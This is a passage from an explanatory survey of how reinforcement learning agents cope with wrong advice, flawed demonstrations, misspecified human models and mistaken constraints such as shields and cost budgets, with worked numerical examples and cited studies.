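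After 400 trials, Mario fell into chasms about 16% of the time with the best advice from participants, compared with 34% with either deliberately bad advice or no advice. The agent also learned through its Q-values when to apply advice, without rewriting the rule's conditions. For example, it learned that jumping to the right near an enemy worked if the enemy was to the right at a medium distance, but not if it was above Mario.

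Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, tied the amount of listening to the agent's progress. Their agent searched mazes in a copy of the game Minecraft. At each step it either explored at random, used its own Q-values or asked a simulated trainer which actions were good. When it was not exploring, the probability of asking was

p = 1 / [1 − ½ ln(l / l_max)]

where l is the current prediction error of its neural network and l_max is the largest error so far. At the largest error the agent always asks. When the error has fallen to a hundredth of that, it still asks 30% of the time.

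The trainer judged each action as good or bad, so an accuracy of 50% was equivalent to random guessing. Even then, the agent did about as well as one without a trainer. Lin and colleagues concluded that their agent can benefit from any trainer who is right more than half the time. The threshold is the same as in policy shaping, and the simulated errors were random in both cases.

The formula also measures only how well the network predicts its own targets, not how good the trainer's advice is. A second check compared the trainer's recommendations with the network's choices and made the agent rely less on the trainer when they disagreed. This check slightly slowed learning with a perfect trainer and seemed to cancel the benefit of advice from less accurate ones. This is understandable, since an untrained network's choices are a poor standard for judging a trainer.

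### Advice that only steers exploration

These methods share the principle that mistaken advice slows learning but need not affect the final policy. This holds if the advice affects only which experiences the agent gathers, and the agent learns from what actually happened and keeps trying alternatives.

*Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a guarantee. It uses R-MAX, an algorithm that learns a model of the task by recording where each action leads and what reward it gives. R-MAX assumes that any action it has not tried enough gives the maximum reward, so it normally heads for the nearest such action. Advice changes which of these actions it tries first. People write the advice in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about time, such as "get the key and then go to the door" or "always avoid the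 nails".

The agent eventually tries every action it can reach, whatever the advice. It then calculates its policy from the recorded results, which the advice cannot alter. The final policy is optimal if actions have predictable results and nearly optimal otherwise. The researchers contrast this with an incorrect hard constraint, which can permanently rule out the best policy.

Even sensible advice can delay an agent in learning the best policy. On a map with one key and one door, agents told to get the key found a decent policy early, but they took longer to reach the optimal one than an agent without advice, which explored nearby areas first. Misleading advice to visit a place far from any good route gave comparable results. The benefit of advice was clearer on ten larger maps with four rooms each. Without advice, the agent never reached the last door in 50,000 steps. It did best when the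 advice covered the dangers to avoid as well as the keys and doors.

### Comparisons from 109 people

*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) applies the principle to robots guided by people who make mistakes. In its method, Human Guided Exploration (*HuGE*), people say which of two states is closer to a goal. A neural network learns from their answers, using the Bradley–Terry model, to estimate how far a state is from the goal. The robot then returns to a state it has already visited, usually one with a short estimated distance, and explores at random from there.

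The robot learned its policy without these estimates. If it tries to reach one place and ends up in another, its actions are still a correct example of how to reach the second place, and HuGE trains the policy on such examples. A wrong comparison can therefore send the robot somewhere useless without causing it to learn a false route.

To test this, the researchers added random noise to the distances a simulated person used for the comparisons. In a maze where the start was about 1.6 units from the goal, noise of size 1 produced three apparent goals in the network's estimates. The robot learned to reach all three, including the real one. With more noise, the robot needed more steps, but its final policy was no worse. An agent that used the estimates as its reward could have settled permanently at one of the false goals. In the same study, agents that learned a reward from comparisons failed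 on several tasks that HuGE solved.

HuGE also learned a simulated kitchen task from 2,678 comparisons by 109 people in 13 countries. It did better with these than with simulated comparisons, which suggests that it can handle ordinary human inconsistency. But neither test included a mistake that everyone shares. HuGE chooses states at random, and the probability of choosing a state falls exponentially with its estimated distance from the goal. If everyone believes the goal is behind the wrong door, and this lowers the correct route's score by 10 points, the robot picks a state on the wrong route about 22,000 times as often as a comparable one on the correct route. It might still find the goal eventually, but the mistake would make the search much longer.

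### Language models as advisers

Language models can now supply advice cheaply, so recent work tests how agents handle mistakes in it. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write a program that recommends actions in a grid world where an agent had to find a key, unlock a door and fetch a box. The agent followed the program on 25% of steps at first, falling to 2.5% as exploration declined. An agent without advice learned almost nothing.

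The researchers then damaged the program by replacing one or two of its skills with random actions. When random moves replaced the search for the box, the program alone earned a return of about 0.2, but the agent eventually reached about 0.9. In the hardest case, where random moves replaced the skills for reaching both the door and the box, the agent's return levelled off at around 0.6.

These agents began with an estimate of how promising each state was, which was the same for every action. This gave them a head start, much like Wiewiora's initial Q-values, without favoring the program's mistakes. When the researchers instead trained the network on the program's actions, returns started high, collapsed to nearly zero and, with one damaged skill, had recovered to only 0.4–0.7 by the end of training. The same advice therefore did much less harm when it guided exploration than when the agent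 also copied it. But random actions are a mild form of bad advice, because the agent can still take the right action by chance.

*When Does External Guidance Help LLM Reasoning?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to phase out guidance when training language models. Early in training, the signal from a model's own attempts varies widely, and guidance can steady it. Later, the signal varies less while the bias from the guidance accumulates, so the best weight for guidance falls over time.

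Another option is to judge guidance by its outcome. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method in which a guided attempt that ends in a wrong answer adds nothing to the training signal, so the guidance at worst wastes computing time. This protection depends on the answer checker, and faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer can still pass.

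Agents can also decide whether to ask for advice. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, have the agent infer what type of adviser it has and weigh the benefit of a suggestion against the downside of requesting it. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that predicts the value of a language model's advice. Its tests include deliberately corrupted advisers.

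### When mistakes cost more than time

The principle fails if a single trial can do lasting damage. On Toro Icarte and colleagues' larger maps, falling into a hole lost the agent 1,000 points and ended the attempt. Agents whose advice covered only keys and doors always fell into a hole before reaching the last door. In a simulation, the agent starts again. Toro Icarte and colleagues also tested the advice "step on every nail", which brings a penalty of 10 points per nail in a grid world but could destroy a real robot's tyres. Their guarantee covers the agent's final policy, not the damage done while learning it. Policy reuse doesn't prevent this damage either, because the agent carries out every new recommendation at least once.

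The principle also fails if the agent explores too little to find the better action. Suppose an agent must make five correct moves in a row to get a large reward, and any wrong move sends it back to the start. An untrained agent that chooses between two moves at random succeeds once in 32 attempts on average. If it follows wrong advice 80% of the time and chooses at random otherwise, it succeeds once in 100,000.

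Dropping the advice may come too late if it has already led the agent to a smaller reward. The agent's own Q-values then favour the wrong moves, so it usually keeps making them even without the advice. With ε = 0.1, it makes each correct move only 5% of the time and finds the large reward about once in 3.2 million attempts.

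## Demonstrations by imperfect people

An agent that follows advice can still find out from its rewards that the advice was bad. An agent that learns only from demonstrations receives no rewards, so it has nothing to compare them with. The simplest method of this kind, *behavioural cloning*, treats every demonstrated action as the correct answer for the state in which it occurred. It adjusts the policy π to make these actions as probable as possible, often by minimizing the loss

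L = −Σ log π(a | s)

over all pairs of a state s and an action a in the recordings. The resulting policy, or clone, reproduces good and bad actions alike. It can also fail when every demonstrated action was good.

### Every action counts as correct

In the corridor, the loss is lowest when the policy matches the action frequencies in the recordings. If a careless demonstrator steps left 70% of the time on every square, so does the clone, and it needs on average about 23 steps instead of 10 to get out from square 10. Always taking the most frequent action removes these random errors but not systematic ones. If the demonstrator steps right every time on square 3, the clone does too, whether it copies the frequencies or takes the most frequent action, and it never gets past that square. The loss there is zero, the lowest possible value, so the training loss doesn't show the error.

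In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, Bedi (2026) measured the effect of a repeated mistake in demonstrations of a simulated task where a robot arm lifts a bowl and carries it to a plate. In 64 of 80 scripted demonstrations, the gripper opened too early and dropped the bowl. A policy cloned from all 80 succeeded in 3.3% of its attempts, while one cloned from only the 16 correct demonstrations succeeded in 93.3%. Bedi chose an extreme share of bad data and thinks 20–40% is more typical.

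Demonstrations can also conflict when all of them are right. Suppose a robot is heading for a post. Half of the demonstrators pass it one metre to the left (−1) and half one metre to the right (+1). If the clone outputs a single position f and minimizes the squared error, its average loss is

½(f + 1)² + ½(f − 1)² = f² + 1

This is lowest at f = 0, so the clone steers into the post, although no demonstrator did. Bedi encountered a similar problem. The network averaged upward and downward movements near the bowl unless its input included the current phase of the task.

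A policy can avoid this by giving separate probabilities to different actions, so that it passes the post on one side or the other. But it has no way to distinguish an alternative strategy from a mistake. If one demonstrator in ten hits the post, the policy will steer toward the post about 10% of the time.

### Copying errors that add up

A clone copies its demonstrator imperfectly, and its small errors can take it to states that the demonstrator never visited. It has no examples to follow in those states, so it is likely to make more errors. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting losses can grow with the square of the task's length.

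Suppose the clone picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the demonstrator visits, the task has T steps, and the loss on each step is at most 1. In the worst case, the clone never recovers from its first error and loses 1 on every remaining step. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, about 50 steps remain after a first error on average, so the expected extra loss is about 100 × 0.001 × 50 = 5. If the clone recovered immediately, the loss would be only 0.1. The general bound on the extra loss is εT², which is 10 here and quadruples when the task is twice as long.

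More recordings of the same kind may not help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained an agent to imitate a person steering a kart around a track it could fall off. Recording extra laps did not improve the agent, because the laps were all very similar and contained no examples of recovering from a mistake. In another game, an agent trained to imitate a planning program often got stuck right in front of obstacles, because the program always jumped from further away and the recordings contained no examples of getting unstuck.

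Ross and colleagues' solution, *DAgger* (Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples:

1. Train a clone on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the clone act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new clone on everything and repeat from step 2.

The bound then becomes roughly uTε, where u is the most a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 3, the bound in the example above falls from 10 to 0.3. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off the track.

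DAgger changes which states the expert labels, but it still treats the labels as correct. If the expert wrongly believes "right" is the correct step on square 3, the clone keeps returning to that square, and each round adds more copies of the wrong label.

Later work showed that the quadratic growth can be avoided in some tasks and that the problem is worse in others. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that growth is only linear for cloning with the logarithmic loss above if the expert always acts the same way in the same state and the learner can represent the expert's policy. The guarantee compares the clone with the demonstrator, so an accurate copy of a bad driver satisfies it.

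Robots often have continuous actions, such as a steering angle, which a clone can approximate but never match exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the physical system naturally dampens disturbances. This applies to any method that learns only from the recordings and produces a smooth, deterministic policy. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid the problem, as can diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise. Cloning also works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. A robot may therefore learn how to recover from errors by copying a demonstrator who drifts off course and corrects it, which a flawless demonstrator would never show.

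### Skilled and unskilled operators

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a study known as robomimic, provides the best-known measurements of how demonstrators' skill affects robots. Six people remotely controlled simulated robot arms. The researchers classed two as better, two as okay and two as worse, and collected 100 demonstrations per group for each task. In the Can task, the robot puts a can into a bin, and in Square it fits a square nut onto a rod. All the demonstrations succeeded, but less skilled operators took longer.

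The table shows success rates for ordinary cloning and for a network with a memory of earlier observations.

| Demonstrations | Can, ordinary | Can, with memory | Square, ordinary | Square, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 worse | 57% | 92% | 22% | 39% |
| 100 okay | 72% | 95% | 27% | 45% |
| 100 better | 83% | 99% | 59% | 66% |
| 100 better and 100 worse | 76% | 100% | 47% | 73% |

Adding the worse operators' demonstrations to the better ones hurt the ordinary clone and helped the one with memory. Whether a demonstration is good enough to use therefore depends partly on the learner. Memory may help because people act on what has just happened as well as what they see. Someone who has just missed a grasp behaves differently from someone about to try for the first time, even if the robot arm is in the same position.

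In another test, one operator recorded 100 successful placements of the can and 100 throws that missed the bin. Cloning with memory, which imitated both kinds alike, succeeded 70% of the time. Two reinforcement learning algorithms that learned from the recordings but could not practise succeeded only 45% and 6% of the time. The rewards in their data distinguished the successful demonstrations from the failures, but the algorithms could not make good use of this information.

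The researchers also found that a clone's error in predicting people's actions on held-out demonstrations was a poor guide to how well it did the task. Choosing the version with the lowest error gave a success rate 10% to 100% lower, in relative terms, than choosing the version that performed best in the simulator.

### Filtering out bad demonstrations

A common remedy is to remove poor demonstrations before training. *TUCO* (2026) distinguishes methods that evaluate a demonstration by its own properties, such as smooth movement, from methods that evaluate it by its effect on the trained policy. The first kind uses far fewer resources because it needs no training or trial runs.

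*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) proposed a score for demonstration quality that takes about ten seconds to compute for a whole dataset. The score is the total power of the slow and fast oscillations that make up the movement of the robot's hand, on the assumption that jerky movements have more power. On a version of the Can task with demonstrations from 15 untrained people, removing the half of the demonstrations with the highest scores raised the success rate from 31% to 86%. Removing demonstrations according to skill labels instead raised it to 71%.

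The researchers also asked five older adults at a retirement facility, most of them in their eighties, to teach a robot to open a microwave. Each gave 15 to 20 demonstrations, which the researchers used to adapt π0.5, a general-purpose robot model. When trained on all the demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 15% of its attempts on average. After the researchers removed the 40% with the highest scores, it succeeded in 38%.

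The improvement is substantial, but smoothness may not explain it. By Parseval's theorem, power summed over all frequencies is proportional to the sum of the squared positions. Shuffling a recording's positions would leave this sum unchanged, so the score cannot measure smoothness. It does tend to increase with the recording's duration. Sojib and colleagues compared their score with path length and jerkiness, but not with duration, so removing the longest recordings might have worked about as well.

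*Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026) found this problem in another smoothness score, SAL. In the robomimic Can data, SAL ranked a random demonstration by a better operator above one by a worse operator 95.2% of the time, and duration alone did so 95.7% of the time. Among demonstrations of similar length, SAL fell to 63%, while average jerk, a cruder measure, reached 90%. The similar-length comparison included only seven demonstrations by worse operators, but the same pattern appeared in the Square task.

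Filtering can also do harm. Bassi tested a score called TED, which measures how far a movement strays from a smoothed copy of itself. Clones trained on demonstrations selected using TED succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 36% for random selections of the same size. Failed attempts, in which the arm hovered gently near the can, scored better than successful ones, which required large, decisive movements. TED again came last with a diffusion policy, but the difference was still uncertain after five training runs.

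In Bedi's experiment with the bowl, the filter that was best at telling defective demonstrations from correct ones did not produce the best policy. Its policy succeeded 13.3% of the time, while a much less accurate filter produced one that succeeded 90% of the time. The less accurate filter compared each recording with the average of a set of correct demonstrations, so it had evidence that most users would lack. Every filter kept 60 of the 80 demonstrations, and at least 44 of those 60 were defective. A 90% success rate is surprising for a policy trained on so many defective demonstrations, and the result comes from one task with three training runs per filter.

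Looking for outliers is a poor way to find bad demonstrations when mistakes are common. One of Bedi's filters removed recordings with unusual actions, but a policy trained on the rest did no better than one trained on all the recordings. After dropping the bowl, the arm made many small, ordinary movements, while a proper grasp looked unusual. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) also distinguishes demonstrations that look unusual from those that harm the policy. Sojib and colleagues note that several other filters assume most demonstrations are good, much as methods for rating trainers assume most trainers are competent.

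Methods that judge demonstrations by their effect often use *influence functions*, which estimate how the trained policy would change if one demonstration counted slightly more. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) reports success rates up to 23.2% higher in robomimic and 30.0% higher on real robots than with filters based on states and actions. But these methods need a standard for deciding which changes are improvements. Judging the policy by how well it predicts other demonstrations requires those demonstrations to be good, while judging it by task success requires someone to let the robot try the task and record the outcome.

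### Working out what the demonstrator wanted

*Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates the reward the demonstrator was pursuing. An agent then learns to pursue that reward itself, so it can leave out the demonstrator's detours. Zhang and colleagues note in their 2021 survey that policies learned this way are often more robust than clones, because the agent practises in the environment and learns from the states it reaches.

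The learner needs an assumption about how mistakes arise, since otherwise it would have to treat every detour as intended. The usual one is *noisy rationality*. The demonstrator chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the action's value to the demonstrator. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows, the best action becomes almost certain. With two actions, this gives

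P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)), where d = Q(left) − Q(right)

Suppose a demonstrator in the corridor wants to reach one of its two ends, and the learner doesn't know which. A step towards the desired end is worth 1 more than a step away from it. Each observed step left then multiplies the odds that the demonstrator wants the left end by e^β.

| β | Steps in the right direction | Factor per step | Odds after three steps left |
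|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.20 | 55% | 1.2 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 4 | 64 to 1 |
| 2.94 | 95% | 19 | 6,859 to 1 |

Policy shaping assigns these factors to labels from a trainer with a consistency C of 0.5, 0.55, 0.8 and 0.95. In this example, β equals ln[C/(1 − C)], so it is another way to set reliability. A wrong β misleads the learner in the same ways as a wrong estimate of C.

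Unlike C, β makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. In the original corridor, with its exit on the left and a discount factor of 0.9, the Q-values for left and right differ by 0.15 on square 3 and by 0.04 on square 10. A demonstrator with β = 9 would step left 80% of the time on square 3, but only 59% of the time on square 10.

A learner can infer only the product of β, the person's reliability, and d, the strength of their preference, from the demonstrations. If someone goes left 80 times out of 100, βd is about 1.39. They could have a β of 1.39 and a preference of 1, or a β of 13.9 and a preference of 0.1. A careless person with a strong preference therefore looks the same as a careful person with a weak one. This doesn't matter if β is the same everywhere, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which behaviour is best. But if people are less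 reliable when a decision is difficult, the learner will conclude that they care less about it.

Noisy rationality covers only random errors. Suppose a demonstrator wants to leave the corridor but wrongly believes that the exit is on the right, and so steps right from square 3 in all ten recordings. As in policy shaping, the learner treats each repetition of the mistake as independent evidence. It concludes that the demonstrator wants to reach the wall, and it trains an agent to go there.

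### Different goals, identical behaviour

A learner that tries to infer a demonstrator's mistakes along with the goal cannot separate the two from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and false beliefs. The learner sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

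For any policy and any reward, some planner connects them. The demonstrator who always walks right fits all of these descriptions:

- The person wants to go right and acts perfectly rationally.
- The person wants to go left and always does the opposite of what would help.
- The person wants nothing and walks right out of habit.
- The person wants to leave and is mistaken about where the exit is.

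More recordings would not show which description is correct, even if they came from other corridors, because each description can be extended to fit whatever the person does there. The problem remains even when the learner already knows exactly what the person would do in every state, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Using the theorem by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards, they show that an agent with no further assumptions cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

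When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The first three descriptions are almost as short as a description of the behaviour itself. For example, "rational" can mean taking the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward can be 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds very little length, so people cannot use simplicity to distinguish a sensible account of someone's goals from its exact opposite.

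They argue that a realistic description has to be longer because it must specify which biases a person has and how strong each one is. This claim is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational. The proof that reversed goals are about equally simple does not depend on it.

The learner therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, beliefs about goals or rationality that do not come from observing behaviour. They point out that people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree, so people must share such assumptions. Even a weak assumption can rule out a great deal. For example, if the learner assumes people do better than chance at getting what they want, it can reject the second description in the list.

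Another option is to build specific biases into the learner's model of the person. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2015 method by Evans and colleagues that infers a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. This can explain why someone who wants to save money keeps spending it, but only if the researchers included the relevant bias. A learner can also study a person's mistakes in tasks where the goal is known and assume the person makes similar mistakes elsewhere.

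Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model of the demonstrator can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also identified conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so that better models of people are worth having even if they are never exact.

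*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that the noisily rational model is robust to a wrong β, since this only rescales the reward, but that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a person values one reward twice as much as another but chooses the smaller one, because it is two steps away and the larger one is eight. A discount factor of 0.8 explains this choice. A learner that assumes 0.99 cannot attribute the choice to impatience, so it has to conclude that the distant reward is worth at most 1.06 times as much to the person as the near one.

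### Doing better than the demonstrator

To outperform a demonstrator, an agent needs information that the demonstrations alone do not contain, such as a ranking of them. In 2019, Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced *T-REX*, which learns a reward from demonstrations that someone has ordered from worst to best. It uses the same comparison model as reward learning from human preferences. If the demonstrators collected two, four and six coins, an agent that copies them might collect about four. But a reward that fits the ranking could increase with every coin, and an agent trained on it would try to collect more than six. With demonstrations from partly trained agents, T-REX surpassed the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games.

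People can often rank behaviour that they could not perform. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which agents trained on people's scores became better at the task than the people who had scored them. But more than one reward can fit the same ranking. If the better demonstrations were also longer, the learned reward may favour long attempts rather than good ones.

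A second method by Brown and colleagues, *D-REX*, needs no human ranking. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, adds more and more random actions to the policy's behaviour, and ranks the noisier versions lower. This is reasonable if the demonstrator is roughly competent. But if the demonstrator always walks to the wrong end of the corridor, random steps are an improvement, so D-REX would rank the versions in the wrong order and learn a reward for going to the wrong end.

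Another option is to multiply each demonstration's term in the cloning loss by a confidence weight between 0 and 1. If six novices step right on square 3 and four experts step left, an unweighted clone goes right 60% of the time. With a weight of 0.25 for the novices and 1 for the experts, it goes left 73% of the time. This requires a judgement of each demonstration's quality, or at least a record of who gave it. *ILEED*, a method that Beliaev and colleagues published in 2022, uses such a record to estimate each demonstrator's expertise in different states while it learns the policy. It outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 tests, which included robomimic tasks and chess. Without an outside check, though, it can still rate demonstrators as experts when they share a common error.

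The environment reward is the most direct check. If the agent can practise and measure its success, it needs demonstrations only as a starting point. AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against versions of itself. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only to copy people.

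A year later, according to Zhang and colleagues' 2021 survey, a version that started from random play and used no human games outperformed the original. Human examples are not always worth using when practice is easy to get and the reward is reliable. Go is an unusually favourable case, since a program can play millions of games and the winner is always clear. In Kadkol and Wong's grid world, agents that began by copying a damaged program had only partly recovered by the end of training.

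An agent can lose this advantage if its designers keep treating the demonstrator as the standard. The 2019 survey describes a 2018 method that trained an agent on demonstrations and then learned a reward from comparisons. The method automatically counted every human demonstration as better than anything the agent did. This is usually true while the agent is a beginner. Once the agent overtakes the person, every such comparison wrongly favours the person, and the learned reward pulls the agent back towards the person's mistakes.

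## Wrong constraints and task structures

Advice and demonstrations affect what an agent prefers to do. A constraint affects what it can do at all, and the agent learns freely within that limit. Designers use three main forms:

- A *hard prohibition* removes actions in certain states, such as "never step right from square 3".
- A *cost budget* gives actions a cost as well as a reward and limits the total cost.
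- A *task structure* is an unfinished program for the agent. The programmer writes the parts that seem clear and leaves the other choices to the agent.

### Too strict or too lax

Suppose an agent's best action is worth 10, but a designer wrongly thinks it dangerous and forbids it, and the best permitted action is worth 8. The agent learns the values of all permitted actions correctly and settles on the one worth 8, so it loses 2 on every decision. Its records would look the same if the forbidden action were worth −1,000. If the designer had only advised against the action, an ε-greedy agent choosing among five actions with ε = 0.1 would still try it about once in 50 decisions and could discover the mistake.

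When a constraint forbids too little, the error becomes apparent only when a permitted action causes harm. If a permitted action causes an accident once in 1,000 uses on average, the agent has a 61% chance of using it 500 times without an accident. Even after an accident, the agent learns to avoid the action only if the accident lowers its reward. Otherwise, a person has to notice the problem. Since people notice accidents but not missed opportunities, they will probably make constraints stricter over time as they revise them.

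Contradictory constraints are easier to find. If one rule forbids stepping left from square 3 and another forbids stepping right, the agent has no permitted action there, and a program can detect this before training starts.

### What a shield guarantees

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues enforce prohibitions with a *shield*, a program that blocks unsafe actions during and after training. They compute the shield from a safety specification, which states what must never happen, and a simplified model of how the environment can behave.

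One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres. The valve has to keep its setting for at least three seconds after every switch. The agent has to learn which water levels save energy.

The algorithm treats this as a game in which the agent sets the valve and the environment chooses any flow that the model allows. It finds all states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does, and the shield permits only actions that always lead to these states. Three seconds with an open valve can add 6 litres, so the shield blocks opening it when the level is above 93 litres.

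Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never violates the specification as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. Both guarantees depend on the model, and neither covers a hazard that the designer left out of the specification.

If the valve actually lets in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres can bring the level to 102. If the designer instead assumes an inflow of up to 10 litres per second, the shield blocks opening the valve above 69 litres, which may increase energy use. A single measurement of 3 litres per second refutes the first model, but no measurement refutes the second, because the true inflow is always within its limits.

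If the tank held only 5 litres, the rules would be contradictory, because opening the valve could add 6 litres and keeping it closed could empty the tank. The algorithm would find no safe strategy, so the designer would know immediately that something was wrong, but not necessarily what. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that unstated assumptions make such failures hard to diagnose. Its method states the assumptions explicitly, checks them while the agent acts and repairs the specification when an observation violates them. In the tank example, this could catch the excessive inflow before an overflow, but the overcautious limit would not trigger a repair.

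In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster. A simulated car with a shield never crashed. But the grid-world shields used precise models, so those results show the value of a correct shield and don't measure the damage a wrong one could do.

### Shields built from data

Newer methods estimate the environment's behaviour from data and allow a small risk. Suppose a designer accepts a 5% risk, and an action has caused no accident in ten trials. The simplest estimate of its risk is 0%, but an action with a true risk of 10% would cause no accident in ten trials 35% of the time. A cautious shield uses the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, which is 31% here, and blocks the action. It would allow even a harmless action only after 72 trials without an accident.

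*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) compared shields based on simple estimates with more cautious ones, using 10 to 20,000 simulated samples for each action in each state. The shields based on simple estimates often missed the required safety level with small or moderate samples. The cautious shields met it, but agents using them earned less reward until more data was available. With too little data, the researchers could not construct a cautious shield, so a safety requirement can appear impossible to meet because data is lacking rather than because the rules contradict each other. They measured safety on only 15 episodes per evaluation, too few to distinguish small differences in risk.

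A cautious shield can also block the experience that would correct it. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, update the shield while the agent learns. They found that a shield could keep the agent away from large parts of the environment because it treated unfamiliar actions like dangerous ones. Their agent therefore chooses at random from all actions, including blocked ones, on 5% of steps. In two of five environments, agents without this exception missed better routes. The exception gives up some protection during training so that the shield can be corrected.

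The designer also has to decide how far ahead the shield looks. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses at the start between a safe road and a risky one with a higher reward, and follows it for 100 steps. In the gravity task, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well and can crash into the well. The table shows the average reward and the share of unsafe episodes after training.

| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward | Unsafe | Gravity: reward | Unsafe |
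|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

The accepted risk was 5% in every row. But the shield accounted only for risk within its horizon, not for risks the agent had already taken, so the risk over a whole episode could be much higher. With a horizon of 75 steps, the shield gave no useful protection at the crossroads, where most of the danger evidently came after that.

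In the gravity task, an agent using a shield with the true probabilities earned a reward of 19.86, and 4.5% of its episodes were unsafe. With the learned shield and a 100-step horizon, the agent was about as safe but earned less than half as much, which shows how much caution based on limited data can reduce reward. Caution did not always improve safety. In an aircraft task, cautious shields sometimes kept the agent on the first tolerable route it found, although a safer one may have existed.

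Methods that avoid an explicit model still have this dependence. The guarantee in *ProSh* (2025) depends on the accuracy of a "backup critic", which is an approximation.

### Putting a price on a constraint

With a cost budget, the agent maximizes its expected reward while keeping its expected cost at or below a limit d. A common method turns this into a single objective,

reward − λ · (cost − d)

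and raises the price λ whenever the agent exceeds the budget. This resembles the penalty for breaking a piece of rule advice, except that the algorithm adjusts the price until the agent meets the limit.

Suppose one action earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 1, another earns 8 at no cost, and the budget allows an average cost of 0.25 per decision. The agent can take the first action a quarter of the time and earn 8.5 on average. The penalty per unit of cost settles around 2, because each additional unit of budget would bring 2 more points of reward. This figure, which a hard prohibition doesn't provide, lets the designer judge whether avoiding the action is worth that much reward.

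A penalty weight that keeps rising can also reveal an impossible budget. If a monitor wrongly assigns a cost of 1 to 1% of harmless steps, and the task takes at least 100 steps, even perfect behaviour has an expected cost of at least 1. With a budget of 0.5, the penalty weight keeps rising. But if the designer assigns no cost to a harmful action, the budget does nothing to prevent it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that methods that penalise violations in this way cannot guarantee safety at every moment, since the agent has to exceed the budget before the penalty weight rises.

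### Optimal within the wrong structure

A task structure restricts an agent, but it often looks like help. In Parr and Russell's *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, a programmer writes a partial program, called a *hierarchy of abstract machines*, and the agent learns what to do at the program's "choice states". In a maze with about 3,600 states, Q-learning with such a program needed 270,000 iterations to reach a level of performance that ordinary Q-learning reached after 9,000,000.

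The algorithm finds the best policy among those the program allows. The program "repeatedly choose right or down" excludes every policy that ever goes up or left. If the only way to the goal starts with a step up, the agent can't reach the goal and will learn the best of the policies that fail to reach it.

Parr and Russell allowed for this in their own program by letting the agent choose between two routines for getting around obstacles. One follows the obstacle's walls but fails if the obstacle is hollow on the side facing the agent. The other backs away first, which always works but can waste time. Because the agent had the choice, it could learn where the first routine failed.

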